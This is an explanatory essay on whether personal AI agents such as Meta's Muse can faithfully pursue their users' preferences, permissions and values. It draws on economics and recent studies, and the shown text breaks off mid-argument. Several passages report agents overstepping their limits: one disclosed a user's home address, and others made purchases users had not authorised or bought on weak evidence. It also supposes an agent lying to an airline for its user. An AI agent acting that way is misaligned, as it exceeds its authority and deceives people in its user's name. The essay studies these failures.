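# Whether personal AI agents can faithfully pursue individual users' values

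## What it means for an AI agent to act for one person

A personal AI agent is an AI system that makes decisions and acts for one person, with access to that person's information and accounts. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it can also send an email, fill in a form or pay a bill. Economists use the term "principal" for the person an agent acts for, and a personal agent's principal is its user. Such an agent is worth having only if it does roughly what its user would want. People disagree about whether software can do this, partly because they mean different things by "what the user wants".

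### Advice and delegation

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user names a goal and the agent draws up a plan, then opens a browser, fills out forms, negotiates, and keeps working after the user closes the app. It also picks up details that the user mentioned only once. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, though according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, it completes "low-risk" tasks without approval. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a broader forecast by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".

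One early user's experience shows the difference between taking an agent's advice and delegating to it. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who let the agent Muse into his inbox to clear out old emails. Muse noticed that some shirts he had bought for about $70 had since gone on sale at the same store, and it suggested asking for a price match. The store refused. Muse then drafted a request for a one-time courtesy exception, Lindsey sent it, and he got $54.11 back. This was advice, since Lindsey decided at each step whether to follow Muse's suggestion. He also had Muse telephone companies for him, and it cancelled one subscription and negotiated a lower price on another, which saves him about $500 a year. This was delegation, since Muse decided how to pursue his goal of paying less, including what to say on the phone.

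A user can ignore an agent's mistaken suggestion before it does harm, but learns of a mistaken action only after the agent has taken it. One man told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without his permission.

Most people seem to sense the difference, and for now they mostly let agents look for products but do the paying themselves. By Meta's count, people in the United States and Canada created more than 10 million Muse agents in the first six weeks, and shopping is the most common use. But *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that while 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders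 from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier came to $40 billion, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. That share could be much larger in a year, since the technology has been on the mass market for only three months.

### The hope

The case for going much further rests on transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market beyond the price itself: finding someone to deal with, learning what they charge, agreeing on terms, and checking that they keep to them. Much of this is human time and effort, so neighbours will put up with a leaf blower for years rather than negotiate over it.

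Seb Krier makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. His title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier begins with the things people know about their own lives that no official does. One person will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. Another would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes. Governments cannot gather this knowledge, so they write blunt rules, and the people affected cannot negotiate something better because the effort and expense of bargaining would outweigh the gains.

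Krier proposes giving everyone an agent that he calls a "fiduciary extension of yourself". The agent builds a model of the user's preferences, circumstances, values and resources over many conversations, while the user adjusts its settings. It then conveys those preferences to millions of other agents and makes deals in a split second. His examples range from office thermostats to a charge on diesel fumes in a residential street. Each side agrees only to deals that leave it better off, so the agents can arrange a huge number of small improvements that were previously impractical.

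Krier grants that an agent's model of its user will never be perfect, but his proposal does not require it to be. He wants the model to change as the user does. The agent would operate within the law and its provider's terms of service. Krier expects competition to drive out agents that serve someone other than their users. He concedes that "the hardest part" is designing an agent aligned to its user and producing evidence that it is aligned.

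The same picture has reached at least one public funder. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines agents as "faithful representatives, continuously aligning to our preferences". (Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so these are not quite independent sightings.)

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper, expects agents to cut transaction costs dramatically and describes users as trading the quality of a decision against the effort it takes. People will use an agent either to decide better than they would alone, or to decide about as well, perhaps a little worse, with far less effort. A faithful agent therefore need not find the best option. Someone who accepts a slightly worse hotel to avoid spending an evening on hotel websites may have got exactly what they wanted.

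Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest gains in markets that work poorly today because they require too much effort from people. For example, some methods for matching workers to jobs have attractive properties in theory but require everyone to rank a very long list of alternatives. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph of plain description. The economists leave open whether people would end up better off overall. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers get more applications than they can handle, and the result can be worse for everybody even though each applicant acted sensibly.

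Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a different worry, that an agent's purchases may not quite match its user's preferences. The user then gets the wrong goods, much as if they had made the mistake themselves, and prices can also become distorted. If every buyer is small and the agents' errors are random and independent, the errors cancel out. But if the agents share a bias, say towards a particular marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. This matters for Krier's proposal, whose appeal is that prices would at last carry information about noise, fumes and quiet streets. He expects many agents to be built on a few common models, and such agents may well make the same errors.

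### The principal-agent problem

An owner selling a house wants the highest price. The estate agent, who keeps only a small percentage, may do better by selling fast and moving on to the next house. The owner cannot monitor everything the agent does, and so cannot easily tell a slow market from a lack of effort. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It arises when an agent's aims differ from the principal's and the agent knows more than the principal about its own actions. The usual remedy is a contract that ties the agent's reward to the principal's result.

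Muse is free for most purposes, and Landymore reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees from online checkouts to offset the cost of running it. This gives Meta some reason to prefer an agent that buys, though it is far from proof that Muse oversells. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent is well suited to the platform but may steer customers towards whatever benefits the platform's owner. Muse looks like the user's own agent on an airline's website, but more like a bowling-shoe agent on Facebook Marketplace, which Meta owns. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* responds to this kind of concern by announcing a project with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab to develop agents that are "loyal by design".

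Good intentions at the company would not be enough, because no contract covers every situation. Hadfield and Koh point out that training an AI system poses the same problem, since the developer rewards some behaviour but cannot specify the right reward for everything the system might meet. They write that agents do optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The principal in that comparison is the developer, and the user starts using a system that someone else has already shaped.

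In the textbook problem, everyone also knows what the principal wants, and the only difficulty is getting the agent to deliver it. Shahidi and colleagues observe, however, that designers of a personal agent have to both find out the user's preferences and make sure the agent honours them.

### Preferences and utility

Suppose a user asks an agent for "the cheapest flight to Chicago", and the agent finds three flights. The cheapest costs $140, has a nine-hour layover and lands at eleven at night, four hours after a family dinner begins. Another costs $190, has a short connection and lands at half past five. A nonstop costs $240 and lands at four.

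A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either ranks one higher or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the person ranks one option above a second and the second above a third, the person also ranks the first above the third. If this user has transitive preferences and, on seeing the list, ranks the connection above the nonstop and the nonstop above the layover, then the user also ranks the connection above the layover.

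When both conditions hold over a list like this one, a utility function exists, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Here 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 10, 8 and 1, because so far only the order matters. The numbers do not measure pleasure. If either condition fails, no such numbers exist. If a user's rankings ran in a circle, a flight's number would have to be higher than itself. A user who cannot say whether $100 matters more than being at the dinner has not ranked the two as equal, because adding a dollar to one side would break a tie but would not help this user choose.

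Uncertainty asks for more. The short connection might fail, and then the user has spent $190 and missed the dinner anyway. The standard way to handle this is to weigh the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EU(a)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $a$ is an action, such as booking the connection, $x_i$ are its possible outcomes, $p_i$ their probabilities and $u(x_i)$ their utilities. The person then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Give the missed connection a utility of 0 and suppose that the user has a 70% chance of catching it. With the numbers 10 and 8, booking the connection has an expected utility of 7 and the nonstop wins. With 3 and 2, the connection scores 2.1 and beats the nonstop. Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes identically, and they lead to different bookings. So an agent that acts under uncertainty has to know how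 strongly its user prefers one outcome to another, which the bare ranking leaves out. (For such numbers to exist at all, the user's rankings of gambles must meet further conditions, chiefly that mixing the same extra risk into two options never reverses their order.)

Hadfield and Koh note that AI developers build systems to achieve an objective given the available actions and information, which is how economists already model people. Utility functions appeal to designers because they express an objective in the format these systems need.

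### Four things an agent could be faithful to

An agent that books the $140 flight has followed the instruction exactly. This has some value, because the user can predict what the agent will do and check whether it has done it, and any bad result comes only from the user's own wording. But the user will miss dinner with their family because they will be in an airport.

An agent faithful to the user's preferences would book the connecting flight, or the nonstop if the transfer looked too tight. The user said "cheapest" as shorthand, not expecting the cheapest flight to make them miss dinner. To choose correctly, the agent must know about the dinner and have some idea of how much the user would pay to be there.

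Interests are what is good for a person, whether or not they currently want it. If the same user is two months behind on rent, an agent that can see their bank account might conclude that $50 matters more than one dinner and book the layover after all. If the agent is right, following the literal instruction serves the user's interests better than following their preference. An agent that acts on those interests overrules the user, which many people would accept from a doctor but very few from a travel agent.

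A user's values are what they believe is worth caring about and would give as a reason for choosing. Suppose the user is now dreading the family dinner and would quite like an excuse to miss it, so they prefer the flight with the layover. They also believe in turning up for family, and would be ashamed to find that an agent had quietly arranged their absence. An agent faithful to their values would get them to the dinner. It would also keep track of the reason, so that it could work out what to do if the dinner moved to Sunday and a ranking of Friday's flights no longer helped.

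Krier's phrase combines some of these. A fiduciary must legally act for another person's benefit, which suggests serving their interests, while an "extension of yourself" sounds more like something that carries out your wishes. On most errands, serving a person's interests and carrying out their wishes require the same actions.

The agent could ask whether the user wants to pay $50 more to make the dinner. Muse already checks before it makes a purchase. But a request for approval helps only if it mentions the problem, and a screen showing the lowest fare to Chicago would look fine to the user. Questions also use up the attention that the user was trying to save. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a central design problem, since an agent has to learn when to act alone and when to defer. They expect this to be harder when preferences have many dimensions. They contrast selling a house, where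 the owner mostly trades price against speed, with buying one, where commute, schools, light, layout and dozens of other things matter at once. Booking the flight is more like buying a house, because the user cares about more than the fare even though they asked only for the cheapest flight.

It is unclear whether a faithful agent would need to represent only the fares and the dinner, or also the user's rent, dread, sense of duty, and limits on what the agent may do without asking. It is also unclear whether an agent could learn all this, since users cannot fully say what they want and agents misread some of what they do say. The user's preference may change by the day of the flight, or may have formed only when the user saw three flights in a particular order. Even an agent that understood all this correctly would still have to carry out the task of booking the connecting flight.

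## What the agent would need to know: goals, limits, permissions and manner

Designers tend to put everything an agent knows about its user into one place. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, describe the usual set-up. The agent builds an estimate of the user's preferences, written $\hat p_u$, from instructions, feedback and past behaviour. It then looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it expects to satisfy the user most:

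$$\pi_u^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_u(\tau)\mid \hat p_u\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the course of events the policy leads to, and $R_u$ scores how well those events suit this user. Everything a faithful agent has to know about a person must be represented in $\hat p_u$ and $R_u$. The flight to Chicago shows roughly how much that is.

### Trade-offs and limits

The agent needs to know roughly how much making Friday's family dinner is worth to the user in dollars. Call this amount $D$, and ignore everything else about the flights. The $190 connection costs $50 more than the $140 layover and raises the chance of making the dinner from zero to 70%, so it is worth the extra money if $0.7D$ is more than 50, which means $D$ is above about $71. The $240 nonstop costs another $50 and removes the remaining 30% risk, so it is worth the extra money if $D$ is above about $167. The agent therefore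 doesn't need an exact figure, only whether the dinner is worth less than $71, more than $167, or something in between.

A user may have limits that no saving would justify breaking. Suppose the user keeps the Sabbath and will not travel after sunset on a Friday. In summer the other two flights land before sunset, but the one with the layover does not, so the user would refuse it even if it were free. An agent that records this limit as a $1,000 penalty will break it for any deal worth more than $1,000. Recording it as an absolute rule causes a different problem. Any flight can run late, so a user who accepted no risk at all could not fly on Friday afternoon. The agent therefore also has to know how much risk the user will accept.

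Models already respect a limit stated as a number. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models a shopping task with an explicit price ceiling. Under the more permissive instructions, the models bought a suitable item 91% to 99% of the time, whether it cost 12% of the ceiling or 90%. At 120% of the ceiling, they almost never bought it. Price hardly affected their decisions below the ceiling, but a user who says "up to $250" does not usually mean that $240 is as good as $140.

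### What the agent may do without asking

Even if the agent correctly works out that the user would prefer the nonstop flight, it may not be entitled to buy it. It needs permission, which is authority from the user to take a certain kind of action. A friend may know which car you would choose, but that doesn't entitle them to buy it with your card. Preference and permission can also change separately. For example, a user can withdraw permission to book flights and still prefer the nonstop.

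Permission depends on what the user has granted, not on a good estimate of what they would have granted. A designer might instead treat it as one more preference, since a detailed enough utility function can rank "nonstop, bought after asking" above "nonstop, bought without asking". But an agent following that function could still use the card without authority if the saving is large and it guesses that the user probably would not mind.

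Shimizu and colleagues tested how much the two differ. They used real shoppers' reviews of clothes, along with hotel reviews, to build cases in which everything favoured a purchase: the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the shopper's main worry, the price was normal, and the shopper could return it. Then they changed one factor at a time. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would allow the agent to take: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Together they gave 1,110 answers on 270 cases.

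Even when everything favoured the purchase, people allowed the agent to buy automatically in only 26 of 63 answers. In 33 they wanted it to confirm first, and in 4 they wanted no purchase. The models were much more willing to buy. When the item matched the shopper's taste poorly, they bought it 89% of the time, while people allowed an automatic purchase in 29% of answers. The models were more cautious when the product information left the shopper's worry unresolved, but became less so as the instructions became more permissive. In 60% of the purchases they made on such weak evidence, the model's own output had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

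With the standard prompt, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the human answer did not allow it, depending on the model. Some of this overreach may be obedience to the prompt, which encouraged buying by stating that the user wanted the purchase completed and disliked interruptions. The human answers are also an imperfect standard, because people imagining themselves as a shopper with a given profile may be more or less careful than they are with their own money.

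As a remedy, Shimizu and colleagues propose C3-P, a check just before the purchase. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated worry and the product information. If the information does not settle the worry, the agent asks the shopper to confirm instead of buying. Applied to the logged decisions, this stopped every purchase on weak evidence, for all sixteen models. Under the most permissive instruction it produced 181 requests to confirm, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking. Relying on the shopping model's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60% of these purchases. The result somewhat overstates how well the check works, because the researchers had removed or muddled the evidence themselves and a real product page is rarely so clear-cut. C3-P also checks only the evidence, so it would let through a well-described pair of shoes that the shopper could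 not return.

People also differed over which automatic purchases they would allow. A simple statistical model fitted to 30 or 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79%. But for the one participant who judged every case, a model fitted to answers about clothes was nearly useless for predicting answers about hotels, and vice versa. A user's permissions for one kind of purchase may therefore reveal very little about their permissions for another.

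Users could write their permissions down. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day that included an airport trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. One group approved every action individually. Another wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The 35 people in this second group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask".

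The rules protected them less well. About 60% of the unrequested actions went through in the rule-writing group, against 40% among those who approved every action individually, and nine in ten of those that went through did so because the person said yes when asked. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. (Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.) Some of these actions may not count as overreach. Yan measures departures from the original request, but a user can reasonably widen a request later in the day, and someone who says yes to a lounge pass may simply want one. The harder cases are those in which people said yes only because they were asked, and the data cannot distinguish these from cases in which people wanted the extra item.

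Users sometimes withhold permission because they want to do a task themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of an activity they would hand to an AI system that could do all of it. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel scored highest at 2.40, just ahead of communication. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51, with almost a third of answers being "none". Even for travel, only 21% of answers were "the entire amount".

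People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation, though trust in the agent had a much larger effect. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust and other factors. They conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", where the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. The comments only partly support this. About a quarter asked for an agent that would both help them and carry out tasks independently, but fewer than 9% explicitly kept approval or a veto for themselves. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI and were judging imagined agents.

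Wheeler and colleagues distinguish between doing the work, leading it, taking part in it and having authority over it. The Chicago user might let the agent find and book the flight, but want to ring their mother personally if the flight is late. A better-worded message from the agent would not help, because the mother wants to hear from her child.

### What the seller learns

The agent has to know about the dinner, but the airline does not, and might charge more if it knew. So the agent needs to know what it may disclose and to whom, but withholding particular facts may not be enough.

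In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer shop for wireless headphones from an AI seller. In one condition, the buyer received a description of its customer but no maximum price. The researchers wrote six descriptions, ranging from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile, to suggest maximum prices from $50 to $500. In the other condition, the buyer received the maximum price as a number, with strict orders to keep it confidential. After each conversation of up to four turns, a third AI system read the transcript and estimated the most the customer would pay. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each customer in each condition.

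The estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of the intended maximum with the descriptions, but by only 21 cents with the secret number. The estimates from the descriptions were still off by $48 on average, and the system put the student at $88. But a seller that can tell the student from the audiophile has most of what it needs to charge them different prices.

The way the agent shopped was enough to cause the leak, even when the transcripts did not say who the customer was. After Alavi and Nozari removed occupations, hobbies and other signs of identity, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The student's agent deliberated over whether $40 more was justified, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and did not object to a price of $399.99. These questions suit each customer, so an agent that stopped asking them would also shop less well.

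Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction in the prompt can close this leak. Their experiment does not quite show that, because they never told the agents with descriptions to be discreet, and the agents with a secret number kept it fairly well. The maximum prices also did not come from real customers, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part. Still, forbidding a whole style of shopping would probably mean losing its benefit. They suggest defences outside the prompt. An intermediary could turn the customer's description into a generic query, the agent could vary the profile it presents, or a service could pool many buyers so that a seller cannot tell whose agent it is dealing with.

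The first of these is easy for the Chicago flight. Airlines post their fares, so the agent can request every Friday flight and pick one in private. Bargaining is harder because an offer reveals something about the person behind it. This is a difficulty for Krier's proposal, which relies on constant bargaining between agents. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for long-lived personal agents, gives an example of an exchange that reveals less. Two agents arrange a meeting by trading acceptable time windows, and neither mentions why its user is busy at ten.

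### Manner and promises

Suppose the user misses the connection. The agent might get them a free seat on the next flight by telling the airline about an invented medical emergency. Many users would like the seat but be appalled by the lie, particularly because the agent told it in their name. Reactions to milder tactics depend more on the person. Bob Lindsey was willing to ask a shop for a courtesy refund, but another customer might have been embarrassed to ask.

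Xu and colleagues distinguish "behavioural" preferences, such as tone and style of reasoning, from "topical" ones about particular subjects, and say the behavioural ones are often stable across tasks. Behavioural preferences cover how an agent should talk to its user, but the user's reputation also depends on how the agent treats everyone else. A person's manner with others can vary a lot; for example, someone may happily haggle with an airline but never with a cousin selling a sofa.

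Obligations to other people are different again, because the user cannot cancel them just by wanting something else. Suppose the user has promised to meet their sister at the airport in Chicago at five. The connection lands at half past five, which is early enough for dinner but too late to meet her. Even if the user no longer feels like meeting her, the promise stands until she releases them from it. Wu and colleagues describe a similar conflict between a work trip and a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks earlier to attend. They would have the agent look for a later departure first, and bring the conflict back to the user if neither commitment can be rescheduled. To do this, the agent has to remember who made the promise and to whom, which a ranking of flights does not record.

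A user also cannot permit an agent to make decisions that belong to other people. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a project manager's agent may postpone an internal launch but may not change what the sales team has promised a customer, because the manager has no authority over that promise.

### When to ask

An agent will be unsure about nearly all of this, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the usual one to work on the value of information from the 1950s and 1960s. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's planned action is a mistake, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. The agent acts without asking if

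$$p\,L<c$$

Suppose the agent plans to book the nonstop but sees a 10% chance that the user has decided to skip the dinner, in which case the layover would be fine and the nonstop would waste $100. The expected loss is $10. The user is in a meeting, and an interruption would take time and concentration worth perhaps $5, so the agent should ask. If the user had mentioned yesterday that they were looking forward to the dinner, the chance of error might be 2% and the expected loss $2, so the agent should book without asking. The break-even chance of error is $c/L$, here 5%.

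This version assumes that asking always prevents the mistake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule, where the agent estimates how much better its decision would be, on average, after hearing the answer:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $y$ runs over the possible answers, $b$ is what the agent believes now and $b_y$ is what it would believe after answer $y$. $V$ is the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. The agent asks only if this value exceeds $c$. The question about the dinner is worth $10, as before, if the user always gives a clear answer. If the user would reply "not sure yet" half the time, regardless of their plans, the question is worth $5 and the agent gains nothing by asking.

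Dong and colleagues tried this on several tasks, including one where an agent sees five of a user's past flight choices and predicts the next. Across the tasks, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But they could run it only because they had supplied the utilities themselves. A correct medical diagnosis counted 10, a correctly guessed animal counted 1, and each question subtracted a fixed amount. Those numbers are good enough for comparing methods, but they don't reflect how much more people value a correct diagnosis than a correctly guessed animal.

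A real agent has no such table. To compute the loss in Chicago, it must know what the dinner is worth, which is one of the things it is unsure about. If it has never heard of the dinner, it will see no chance of error and will not ask. The rule works best for doubts the agent already has, and Shimizu and colleagues' results suggest that models often ignore even those.

The burden an interruption places on the user is no easier to estimate. *LHAW* (2026) tests how an agent's assumptions about this burden affect its work. Agents that assumed their user was a busy executive reached 56% of the checkpoints in their tasks, against 65% for agents that assumed they were working for a supervisor, although the first group gained more from each question. *PRISM* (2026) penalizes only interruptions that the user turns out not to want, which also requires guessing whether the user will want one. According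 to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the burden of a question isn't fixed, because answering it delays every other task waiting for the same person. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by limiting the number of questions per session, but someone still has to choose the limit.

The rule also puts every loss on one scale. Money and time fit that scale fairly well, but the Sabbath does not. If breaking it counts as an infinite loss, the agent must ask about every Friday flight, because each carries some risk of delay. If the loss is finite, a large enough discount will outweigh it. The sister's wait at the airport is a loss to her, but it counts only as far as the user cares about it. Permission fits worst. If the agent buys the nonstop without authority and the user is delighted, the loss is zero, so under the rule an agent confident of that outcome should go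 ahead.

A designer can remove some of these from the calculation. The agent could first discard any flight whose risk of breaking a limit is higher than the user accepts, then check whether it has permission to buy the remaining ones, and then compare the expected loss with the cost of asking. It would still need a rough value for $D$, and few people have assigned a monetary value to dinner with their family.

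## Telling the agent or showing it: stated and revealed preferences

An agent can learn roughly what the dinner is worth to the user in two ways. The user can tell it, in a prompt or in answer to a question, or the agent can infer it from flights the user has booked before. Economists call what a person says they want a stated preference, and what an observer infers from the person's choices a revealed preference.

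Telling an agent what to do works only if users know what they want, can put it into words, and think to mention whatever will turn out to matter. An interview can help with the last. In Anthropic's trial *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods for a group of volunteers. The company's model Claude first interviewed each volunteer about what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's prompt.

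Showing the agent what they want is easier for users than telling it, because they don't have to describe their preferences. But their past choices have to resemble their future ones, and the agent needs some theory of how people's wants lead to their choices. A user who has always booked the cheapest flight may not care about comfort, or may have been short of money.

### Thirteen choices against a prompt

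*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two channels directly. In the study, 267 US adults made thirteen choices between two lotteries, such as a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. Later they chose from thirteen new but similar pairs, without knowing that the AI's choices would be checked against theirs.

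One agent saw only a subject's first thirteen choices, and another saw only a prompt the subject had written. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried to predict the subject's later choices. A subject's bonus could depend on a lottery that either agent had picked, so subjects had a financial reason to write a good prompt.

The agent shown the subject's choices got 74% of the thirteen questions right, or about 9.6, and the agent given the prompt got 71%, or about 9.2. The gap is too consistent across subjects to be chance, but few users would notice it. An agent with no information about the subject got 65% right, or about 8.5 questions, so most of the success came from knowing how people in general choose. Two observed choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the more revealing pairs. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, raised the agent's accuracy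 only to 68%.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write a prompt for each subject from the subject's thirteen choices, under the same instructions. An agent that read only Claude's prompt scored 73%, which was not statistically different from the score of the agent that saw the choices, so a prompt can carry the information. The human prompts averaged 239 characters, or two or three short sentences, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude did, and Claude wrote much more about "expected value".

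This doesn't quite show that people can't describe their preferences, since they had to stay on the writing page for only a minute and some may not have bothered. Ellis and Huang found a smaller gap between the two agents when a subject's prompt resembled Claude's, but the resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that gap. Not every model writes such prompts well, either. When Ellis and Huang repeated the work with GPT-5.4, its prompts scored 71%, no better than the ones people had written.

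The results varied widely between subjects. The agent with the choices predicted better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation is surely luck, because one question out of thirteen is worth almost eight percentage points. There is a clearer pattern among people whose choices depart from expected utility in the ways that the economist Maurice Allais described. Each additional departure was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The two agents did about equally well among people with no such departures. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to articulate, though a person can still act on them.

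Subjects also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they had more faith in, but they were often wrong. Those who chose the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. People were right on average to choose the data, though they greatly overestimated its advantage. The agents often differed by only a single question, so it would be harsh to call this a failure of self-knowledge. Still, a designer who lets users choose between describing themselves and handing over their history should not expect them to know which will work better.

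### What lotteries leave out

The scoring somewhat favours choices over written prompts, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by what the subjects chose later. Suppose a subject resolves to stop chasing long shots, writes that in the prompt, and then chases three more. The agent that follows the prompt is marked wrong on all three, though the subject might be glad to have had it. Ellis and Huang note that when people act on impulse, or say what sounds respectable, their true preferences may be unclear.

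Lotteries also leave out nearly everything else an agent would need to know to book the flight to Chicago. The prizes are all money, the probabilities are on the screen, and nobody else is affected. A textbook formula based on each person's attitude to risk predicted 75% of the later choices, about as many as the AI agent predicted from the same data. Knowing that attitude helps when the user might miss a connection, but it doesn't help the agent predict whether the user would lie to an airline or keep a promise to a sister.

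Past choices reveal a limit only if some option would have broken it. If a user's last thirteen flights were all on weekdays before noon, the agent could not learn from them that the user keeps the Sabbath, but the user could tell it in one sentence. Choices also leave out the user's reasons, which the agent would need if plans changed. The small advantage of showing over telling therefore probably holds for repeated choices of one kind, but it is not safe to assume that it extends to limits and promises.

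An agent could use both channels, but then it needs a policy for when they disagree. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the two Claude agents made different predictions about a quarter of the time. A Claude agent with both kinds of information followed the prompt in 67% of those cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed. So a user who says one thing and does another may get a different booking depending on which company's model runs the agent, and probably won't know that the agent had to choose between the two.

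### One goal, many prompts

A poor prompt might reflect a muddled preference or muddled writing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra ruled out the first possibility by giving all participants the same goal. Each participant wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a larger bonus the more of that $4,000 their agents won. They could rehearse the negotiation as often as they liked before submitting their instructions. A separate group bargained over the same car themselves.

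Agents built on the same model and pursuing the same goal still reached different deals. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, its summary of the study, that the variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher among agents than among people. That is a modest difference, about 8% in standard deviation. Imas and colleagues themselves describe the spread among people as similar to that among agents, if not smaller.

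About 73% of the variation in how the money was divided depended on which people had written the instructions. eLLMo, which reports this figure, has a commercial interest in the finding, but the figure agrees with the one in Bronevetsky's notes on a talk by Imas, *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Imas and colleagues found that the writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained 16.9% of the variation, while numerical representations of the prompts' text explained 63%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Using a better model made little difference.

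Everyone had the same reason to want as much of the $4,000 as possible, so the differences between prompts mostly reflected how well people pursued that goal through an agent. Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency". Differences in this skill are a problem for the idea that an agent is faithful if it follows its instructions, because two users with the same goal can each have an agent that does what the prompt says, and one can still get a much worse car deal.

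eLLMo also reports that agents split the money evenly in about 14% of cases, while people bargaining for themselves did so in about 35%. Perhaps people who would have felt greedy asking a stranger for more than half did not think to tell their agents so. If so, the agents missed something their users cared about. But an even split, at $20,000, is also the easiest number to agree on, and two tired people may settle there without thinking about fairness. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it rewarded participants only for money.

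### Why behaviour fits opposite goals

More data and better predictions would help with many of these problems, but they would not be enough for the agent to learn what its user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who could predict what a person would do in every situation still could not work out the person's goals from this knowledge alone.

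The argument treats behaviour as the product of two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function $R$, which scores how much the person wants each outcome. The other is a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, or policy $\pi$. The observer sees only $\pi$, and many pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce it. In particular,

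$$\pi=p(R)=(-p)(-R)$$

Here $-R$ reverses every preference in $R$, and the planner $-p$ treats any goal as $p$ would treat the opposite goal. If $p$ picks the best option, $-p$ picks the worst.

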